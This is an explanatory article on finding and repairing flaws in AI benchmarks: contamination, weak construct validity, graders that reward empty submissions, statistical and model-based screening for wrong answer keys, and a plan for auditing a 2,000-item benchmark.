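A model that saw an item and its solution during training may answer from memory, a problem researchers call contamination. An item can be contaminated for some models but not others, and its text doesn't show which, so reviewers cannot find contamination by reading items.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether other models had memorized tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, original fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reveal details of the task from memory, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the solution and could give it away, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

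All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change from a task's identifier and part of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original fix word for word. Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, from only an identifier.

These examples are strong evidence that the models had seen some tasks, but OpenAI did not publish the number of affected tasks or estimate how much memorization raised any score. A failed probe would be weaker evidence that a model had not seen a task, since the model may remember more than 15 turns of questions reveal. OpenAI also ran the procedure on SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

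A model's memory can hide a grading fault. The tests for one Django task require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and the model then included it. An engineer reading the task could have spotted the unfair test, but only the model's reasoning revealed that it passed by using what it remembered about Django.

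When developers publish their training data, a program can search it for benchmark items. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) matched images and captions across files and found that 13,111 of the 26,122 samples in one test set (50.2%) were also in the training files of a program that rates captions. Most developers of leading language models don't publish their training data, so outsiders often search the web instead, which shows only that an item could have been in the training data.

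Balepur and colleagues searched the web for up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. They report that models tend to score higher on questions that are online. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on these questions and 75% on the rest, but in eight of the 12 benchmarks they did slightly worse on the questions found online. Removing those questions left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Questions found online may also be easier or harder than the others, so the gap on MMLU does not isolate the effect of memorization.

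### Coverage and validity

A benchmark can fail to support the claim its builders make about it even when every item is flawless. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that students take without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a high score does not predict how a model will do with large numbers, even if every question is sound.

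For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. The table lists some of their findings.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define the ability they measure | 78.2% |
| Choose items only because the data were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Choose items partly for that reason | 27.0% |
| Use random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
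| Give evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |

Among the benchmarks with a definition, 47.8% used one that experts dispute, such as a definition of "harmlessness". The percentages are less precise than they look, because when two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged only 0.52 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect. That disagreement probably doesn't explain the low figure for statistical tests, but the reviewers may have differed more on whether a definition was disputed.

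Gaps in coverage are easier to check than disputed definitions. Builders can list the topics or skills that the benchmark should cover and count the items for each. A sample is a poor substitute for this full count. Even if none of 200 sampled programming tasks uses Go, up to 1.5% of the benchmark may still use it.

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for users who want to know whether existing benchmarks cover their needs. A user describes a task, and the tool searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 sets of benchmarks for matches. For writing a function in Python, 87% of the items it returned were relevant, compared with 10% for Go. For writing a story, the share ranged from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction. A language model judged relevance, and it agreed only weakly to moderately with human reviewers. Its errors could obscure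 small differences, but are very unlikely to obscure one as large as the gap between Python and Go.

Models can also rank differently on different sets of items about the same topic. When Diddee and colleagues compared eight models on items about Hinduism, some of the best models on a multiple-choice test came close to last on items that asked them to continue a text. The researchers attribute such reversals partly to differences in format and scoring. Showing that a model knows a lot about Hinduism would therefore require more than one kind of test, even if reviewers had approved every item in each.

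### Credit for doing nothing

Empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because, when a customer's request is impossible, the grader checks that the agent has left the database unchanged. This rule looks reasonable in each task, so a reviewer could approve every one of them. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing also passes 6% of the retail tasks. In WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, the language model that grades tasks with no valid answer accepted an empty reply.

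*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in ComtradeBench, where agents download trade records page by page, remove duplicates and submit the result. The grader awarded points for the format of the submission and for a tidy log, without comparing the records to the correct ones. An empty submission with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct records.

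Leading models scored 97.5 out of 100 on ComtradeBench, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8 because the software around the model handled failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the records. Zhang and colleagues gave those jobs to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Eight models then scored between 0 and 0.974. When they changed only the grader, all the models tied because the surrounding software still did those jobs.

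An empty submission can earn full marks even when the benchmark checks for invalid submissions. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary. The benchmark's check marked the submission invalid, but the grader gave it a perfect score.

Before release, builders can run an agent that does nothing on every task, at almost no cost, and rescale the scores so that doing nothing gets zero. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) rescales scores by subtracting the score of uninformative answers, such as empty text or random labels, and dividing by the gap between that score and a perfect one. On the airline tasks, the agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% and the do-nothing agent passed 38%, so the GPT-4o agent's rescaled score would be (35 − 38)/(100 − 38), or about −5% (author's own calculation).

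Rescaling gives a fairer total, but the grader still does not distinguish an agent that understood the airline's rules from one that did nothing. To fix that, the builders would have to require a reply that refuses the request and gives the correct reason. They should then test the new grader with an agent that refuses everything and one that returns all the information it can find. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned the entire database would pass another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, because the grader only checked whether the right text appeared in the reply.

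## Screening every item and repairing the benchmark

Checking a random sample can give a good estimate of a benchmark's error rate but leave most of the flawed items in place. If 5% of the items are flawed, reviewers who check 200 random items and recognise every flaw will find about ten flawed items, whether the benchmark has 2,000 items or 20,000 (author's own calculation).

| | 2,000 items | 20,000 items |
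|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flawed items found | 10 | 10 |
| Flawed items left | 90 | 990 |
| Error rate after repair | 4.5% | 4.95% |
| Margin of error of the estimate | 2.9 points | 3.0 points |

The precision of an estimated flaw rate depends mainly on how many items people review, but the number of flaws they can repair depends on what fraction of the benchmark they review. To find half of the flaws by random sampling, reviewers have to read half the benchmark. They can find more flaws for the same amount of reading if they know where flaws are likely to be. In screening, a program or a language model examines every item and selects those that may be flawed for people to review.

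### Patterns in model scores

Truong and colleagues look for suspects in results that many models have already produced. They start from the common practice of summing up a model in one number, its total score. If that number captures everything the results reveal about a model's ability, all the questions must measure a single ability, and the chance of a correct answer follows the Rasch model:

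P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. A more able model has a better chance on every question, so models that succeed on one question should tend to succeed on the others.

A wrong answer key reverses this pattern. In an invented example, five strong and five weak models answer two questions. The first question has a correct key, and all the strong models and two of the weak ones get it right. The correlation between being strong and succeeding is 0.65. The second has a wrong key, so the strong models answer correctly but are marked wrong, while two weak models happen to match the key. The correlation is then −0.5 (author's own calculation).

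Truong and colleagues calculate three signals for each question.

| Signal | What it measures | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Average tetrachoric correlation | How success on this question goes with success on each other question, treating every right-or-wrong result as a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale | Low or negative |
| Item scalability | How strongly results on this question vary together with results on the others, relative to chance | Below zero |
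| Item-total correlation | How success on this question goes with the models' total scores | Low or negative |

They tested the signals on GSM8K, where the earlier revision had labeled 88 of 997 questions as ambiguous or having a wrong answer in the key. The signals found these questions faster than two simpler measures of how much the models' results varied, but each signal missed some that another found.

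Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, ranked by tetrachoric correlation. In the benchmark with the best result, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a clear flaw. The GSM8K review also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed. Interpreting a share like 84% requires knowing how common flaws are in the whole benchmark. About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, mostly because of grading faults, so about 30% of randomly chosen GSM8K questions would be invalid too.

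The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, but it needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, and the builders of a new benchmark have to pay to run them first. A sound question can also look suspicious if it requires a skill that most of the benchmark doesn't test, because the models that are best at that skill may have low total scores.

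Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied a more flexible formula to results from 114 models on seven benchmarks. In four of these, an item shows two or more responses to a prompt and the key names the best one. The other three are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science. The chance that a model matches the key is

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

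where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the chance changes with ability. The chance approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit this curve to each item twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. In the first case, stronger models match the key more often. In the second, the strongest models almost never match it, as one would expect of a wrong key. The method flags an item if the second curve fits the results better.

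It flagged 874 of 19,164 items. GPT-5.4 then judged the items after reading models' arguments for both sides. It classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious items, leaving out matters of taste, it classified 95% as mislabeled. Land and Bikel reviewed the highest-ranked items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted the answer key where they saw a matter of taste. For most of the other items, the rates depend on GPT-5.4's judgement alone.

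Auditors without a statistician can do nearly as well by ranking items by how often the ten strongest models' answers differ from the key. Of the top 200 items in that ranking, 91.5% were mislabeled. The more elaborate method's advantage also shrinks with fewer models. Of its top 100 items, 98% were mislabeled with all 114 models, 85% with 15, and 71% with seven, which was slightly worse than the simple ranking.

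Some flags are false alarms. The method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Land and Bikel treat these questions as sound because experts had validated them, and they suspect that the strong models all chose the same plausible wrong option. This produces the same results as a wrong answer key, so a person has to read the question.

Many flagged items had inherited their errors from older benchmarks. In one, the task is to find how far a hawk's prey travels along its curved path to the ground. The original problem's answer is 209.1 metres, but the key became 198.7 when MMLU-Pro expanded the question to ten options with the help of a language model. JudgeBench, which reuses MMLU-Pro questions, copied the wrong key. Anyone who repairs a benchmark should therefore report the corrections to the builders of benchmarks that draw on it.

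### Questions on which every model rejects the key

Yue and Vance, whose study supplied the question about an imported entertainment system, used an even simpler rule. EconoTimes reports that they ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and looked for those where all 12 gave the same answer and it differed from the key. They found 69. The key was wrong in 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose an option that was neither the key nor the models' answer.

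The unanimity rule raises few false alarms but misses most wrong keys. *Are We Done with MMLU?* presents MMLU-Redux, a human review of 5,700 questions, and estimates that 6.49% of MMLU contains errors of some kind. The reviewers had corrected 85 keys among the questions that Yue and Vance used. The 12 models unanimously rejected only 34 of the original keys, so the rule would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

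Human reviewers had also missed many wrong keys, catching 34 of the 63 that the models exposed, or 54%. If they caught the same share of all wrong keys, their 85 corrections imply a total of about 158, of which 114 are now known (author's own calculation). Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. Errors that are obvious to people are probably obvious to models too, so the true total is likely to be higher.

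A control group makes a screen more convincing, and the medical study *From Small to Large* included one. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys of 612 questions from three groups, which the researchers shuffled together to hide each question's group from the model. It answered each question before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then examined all 136 flags and upheld 125.

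| Questions | Reviewed | Flags that survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve tested models failed | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| Random sample of those that all twelve solved | 60 | 0 | 0% |

The result supports checking failed items first, although with zero flags in 60 questions, the flag rate in the last group could still be as high as 5% (author's own calculation). That group could also contain wrong keys that Opus 5.5 accepted because it makes the same mistake as the twelve models. Of the 125 questions, 22 had wrong keys and three had outdated ones. The rest were ambiguous or had a second, equally defensible answer.

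In VQA v2, a set of questions about images, flaws are also concentrated among the questions that models fail. Ten people answered each question, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) counts a question as disputed if at most three of them gave the official answer. By this standard, 13% of all questions are disputed, compared with 53% of those that every tested model failed. For one disputed question, two people gave the official answer, "dissecting worm", while the models gave answers such as "examining specimen". Yes-or-no questions almost never count as disputed, because one of the two answers nearly always gets at least five votes.

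### Agents that inspect tasks

Auditing software can also examine the tasks themselves. Tu and colleagues found the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench with BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings in a single prompt. The model works out what the task requires, checks the parts against one another, and merges any findings that a single fix would resolve. It reports each finding with a severity, a confidence score and supporting evidence.

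Tu and colleagues also tested BenchGuard on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Experts had independently revised 17 of these, correcting 24 problems. Five models audited all 50 tasks in less than 12 minutes for $14.38. At that price, auditing 2,000 such tasks would cost about $575 (author's own calculation).

People still have to review the models' findings. The five models reported 383 findings, 272 of which did not match the experts' revisions. Reviewing these took less than an hour, or under about 13 seconds each (author's own calculation), which is enough time to sort findings but not to verify them. Most were warnings or minor clarifications, but 24 pointed to strong possible inconsistencies in five distinct cases. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this problem, which the experts had missed.

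*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* describes Auto Benchmark Audit, an agent that can open files and run commands. It reads only the task in static mode, and also reads records of other agents' attempts in trajectory mode. The researchers ran static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major faults in 25.7% of them, with rates ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety.

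People reviewed 56 of the major faults the tool reported in 12 prominent benchmarks, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. If the 73% rate holds for all 168 benchmarks, the share of tasks with a major fault falls from 25.7% to roughly 19%, not counting faults the tool missed (author's own calculation). Records of attempts seem to make the reports more reliable, since people fully confirmed 23 of 25 major faults from trajectory mode in SWE-bench Verified.

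The researchers also checked how many problems the tool misses, using 21 that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed in 18 tasks without seeing its findings. In trajectory mode, the tool found 14 of the 21, partially matched 3 more, and missed 4.

### How far model reviewers disagree

Different models find different problems in the same tasks. The table shows the BenchGuard results on the 50 BIXBench tasks.

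| Model | Findings | Expert-identified problems found (of 24) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 11 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 9 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 12 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 13 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 8 | $3.64 |
| All five together | 383 | 20 | $14.38 |

The best single model found 54% of the problems, and the five together found 83%. Since the models are cheap to run, builders who want to repair a benchmark should use several. They should also have humans review every finding, because a majority vote would discard problems that only one model noticed.

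The verdict also depends on what the reviewer sees. On average, Auto Benchmark Audit's static mode rated as major only 53% of the major faults that its trajectory mode found in the same benchmarks.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that an item is sound, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge claims whose truth was known. Applied to an audit, their formula gives the share of wrong keys that two reviewers both accept:

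p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong keys that each reviewer accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If two reviewers each accept 30 of 100 wrong keys and their mistakes are independent, they would accept nine of the same wrong keys. With a correlation of 0.25, the value that Gorbett and colleagues report for models' written verdicts, they would accept about 14 of the same wrong keys (author's own calculation).

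Using models from different families helps only modestly. In one comparison, based on signals inside the models, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides about as much independent information as two voters. Their own study used true-or-false claims and models with public weights, so the numbers may differ for stronger models reviewing exam questions.

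Some shared mistakes are easy to expose by checking whether a model contradicts itself. Gorbett and colleagues present each claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Auditors could similarly ask a model, in separate prompts, whether the keyed answer is the only correct one and whether a rival option is the only correct one. The test can't catch a model that consistently supports the wrong answer.

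### Flaws among the unflagged items

If a screen flags 200 of a benchmark's 2,000 items, and Land and Bikel's rates apply (81% of flagged items are flawed, and 3% of the rest), then 162 flagged items and 54 unflagged items are flawed. Reviewers who check only the flagged items would miss a quarter of the 216 flawed items (author's own calculation).

This example is optimistic because it assumes that 10% of the items are flagged, while Land and Bikel's method flagged less than 5%. At the published rates, their 874 flagged items contain about 708 flaws, and the other 18,290 items contain about 549. The unflagged items would hold 44% of all the flaws (author's own calculation).

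In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of the data that their screen for rating errors had not selected. The data came from HelpSteer2, a collection of model responses that people had graded for training purposes. Their method gives a model one top-rated response as an example and measures whether the example makes similar top-rated responses more or less likely. If it makes them less likely, the example's own rating is suspect. The method selected 70 pairs of similar responses with opposite ratings, and a language model confirmed an error in 18. In 70 random pairs that the method had not selected, the same model confirmed an error in four.

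Errors were 4.5 times as common among the selected pairs as in the control sample, so the screen helped find them. But at the control sample's rate of four in 70, the 2,540 pairs that the screen did not select would contain about 145 errors, eight times as many as it found. The exact confidence interval runs from about 40 to 355 errors (author's own calculation). Song and colleagues could not have estimated how many errors their screen missed without the control sample.

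### FrontierMath and MedCalc-Bench

A benchmark can need extensive repair even after careful vetting by experts. FrontierMath, a set of 350 very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had passed expert review. In an AI-assisted review from May 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set. A correction does not always mean that the answer key was wrong, so the share of wrong keys may be lower.

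Re-reviewing 100 random problems would have covered about 42 of the 147 that Epoch AI later changed. If the reviewers had recognised even half of these, the audit would have shown that the benchmark needed a full review. Fixing only the problems in the sample would have left about 105 of the 147 uncorrected (author's own calculation).

A small human check can add a lot to an automated review. One such review of MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, found at least 27% of the labels suspect and proposed new ones. Physicians then worked through 50 cases and agreed with 74% of the revised labels and 20% of the original ones.

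Fifty cases are more than enough to show that physicians agree with the revised labels more often than with the originals, but too few to estimate either rate precisely. The exact intervals for agreement run from 60% to 85% for the revised labels and from 10% to 34% for the originals (author's own calculation). Physicians would probably agree with more than 20% of the original labels across the whole benchmark, because the review found only about a quarter of them suspect, so the 50 cases probably came mostly from disputed labels. The revised labels also need more work, because the physicians disagreed with about a quarter of them.

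### What repair does to scores and rankings

Whether a repair changes the ranking depends on how differently the models answered the flawed items. The 63 wrong MMLU keys are an extreme case because all 12 models gave the same answer to each of these questions. Correcting the keys adds 61 correct answers, or 1.1 percentage points, to every model's score (author's own calculation), so the order of the models cannot change. Screening by unanimity therefore repairs only errors that affect all the screening models equally.

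Other repairs did change rankings, most clearly on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-R1 moved from near the bottom to second place. Many models score close to the maximum on GSM8K, so a few dozen doubtful questions can decide the order. But in the medical benchmark, removing the doubtful questions raised all scores about equally and barely changed the order. Revising Humanity's Last Exam raised GPT-5.2's score much more.

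Audits of agent tasks also report large effects. Removing the tasks that Auto Benchmark Audit flagged raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the ranking of some models. Removing any group of hard tasks raises scores, so the increases do not confirm that the removed tasks were faulty. For example, if a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and auditors delete 20 tasks, four of which it passed, its score rises from 60% to 70% even if all 20 were sound (author's own calculation). The researchers tested whether agents' failures explained the additional flags in trajectory mode and concluded that they did not. Correcting a task and rerunning the models gives better evidence than deleting it.

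Repair can also lower a model's score. Land and Bikel studied several reward models, which developers use to rate other models' responses during training. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect keys in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlaps with the benchmarks or tuned it to them, but the results don't show which. If 5% of the keys in a benchmark of paired responses were wrong, those items would give such a model a two-point advantage over its peers before correction and a two-point disadvantage afterward (author's own calculation).

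### A plan for a benchmark of 2,000 items

A builder with 2,000 items can combine a random audit with screening. The builder first runs checks on the whole set, such as searching for duplicates, because they take little effort and may change which items remain. The builder then freezes the file.

The first step is a pilot with about 30 random items. Three reviewers judge each item independently, then discuss their disagreements. They aim to agree on what counts as a flaw, find out how long a careful verdict takes, and identify common grading faults. The builder fixes those faults, regrades the responses, and returns the 30 items to the pool. The pilot verdicts do not count toward the error rate because the rules were still changing.

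Next, the builder draws 200 items at random for the main audit. Two people review each item along with several model responses, and a third settles disagreements. If a large share of the items is flawed, the builder should fix the process that produced them instead of screening every item, which would only confirm that most of the benchmark needs work.

Otherwise, the builder screens all 2,000 items. The simplest signal is how often the strongest available models disagree with the answer key. Two or three models can also audit each item directly, and a builder with results from 60 or more models can add the response statistics. Each method finds flaws that the others miss, so the builder should combine their rankings and select the 200 most suspicious items. About 20 of these will already have been checked in the random audit, which leaves about 180 for people to review.

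The random audit also provides most of the sample needed to check the unflagged items. About 180 of its 200 items will be unflagged, and these are a random sample of all unflagged items. Adding 120 more brings that sample to 300. The builder should mix these 120 with the 180 suspect items so that reviewers don't know which are suspect and can't assume that an item is flawed.

The table shows the expected results if the screen performs at Land and Bikel's rates and the reviewers recognise every flaw (author's own calculation).

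| Step | New items reviewed | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 200 | 21.6 |
| Review of suspects | 180 | 145.8 |
| Check of the remainder | 120 | 3.6 |
| Total | 500 | 171 |

Reviewing a quarter of the benchmark in these three steps finds 171 of the 216 flaws, or 79%. A random sample of the same size, 500 items, would find about 54. At half an hour per verdict and two verdicts per item, they take 500 hours, compared with 2,000 for a full review (author's own calculation).

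Based on the nine flaws in the sample of 300 unflagged items, about 45 flaws would remain among the 1,500 items that nobody has read. The exact interval for the error rate among unflagged items is 1.4% to 5.6%, which corresponds to 21 to 84 remaining flaws, or 1.0% to 4.2% of the benchmark (author's own calculation). If that is too many, reviewers can continue with the next 200 items in the suspicion ranking.

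Repairs need checking too, as the hawk question shows. Someone who did not write the correction should solve each changed item without seeing the new key. When a grader changes, reviewers should read some of the responses it newly accepts. The builder then reruns the models on each changed item or, if only the key or grader changed, regrades the old responses.

The builder should publish the definition of a flaw, the random seed, the screening methods and models, and every reviewer's verdict on every item. If the questions have to stay secret, the verdicts can be listed by item number. The builder should estimate the original error rate from the random audit, or from all 500 reviews with the flagged and unflagged items weighted by their share of the benchmark. The estimate of remaining flaws needs its own interval. The builder should also label items that reviewers could not settle, so that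 users can calculate scores with and without them. Publishing scores on both the old and the repaired version shows how much of a model's improvement came from the repair.
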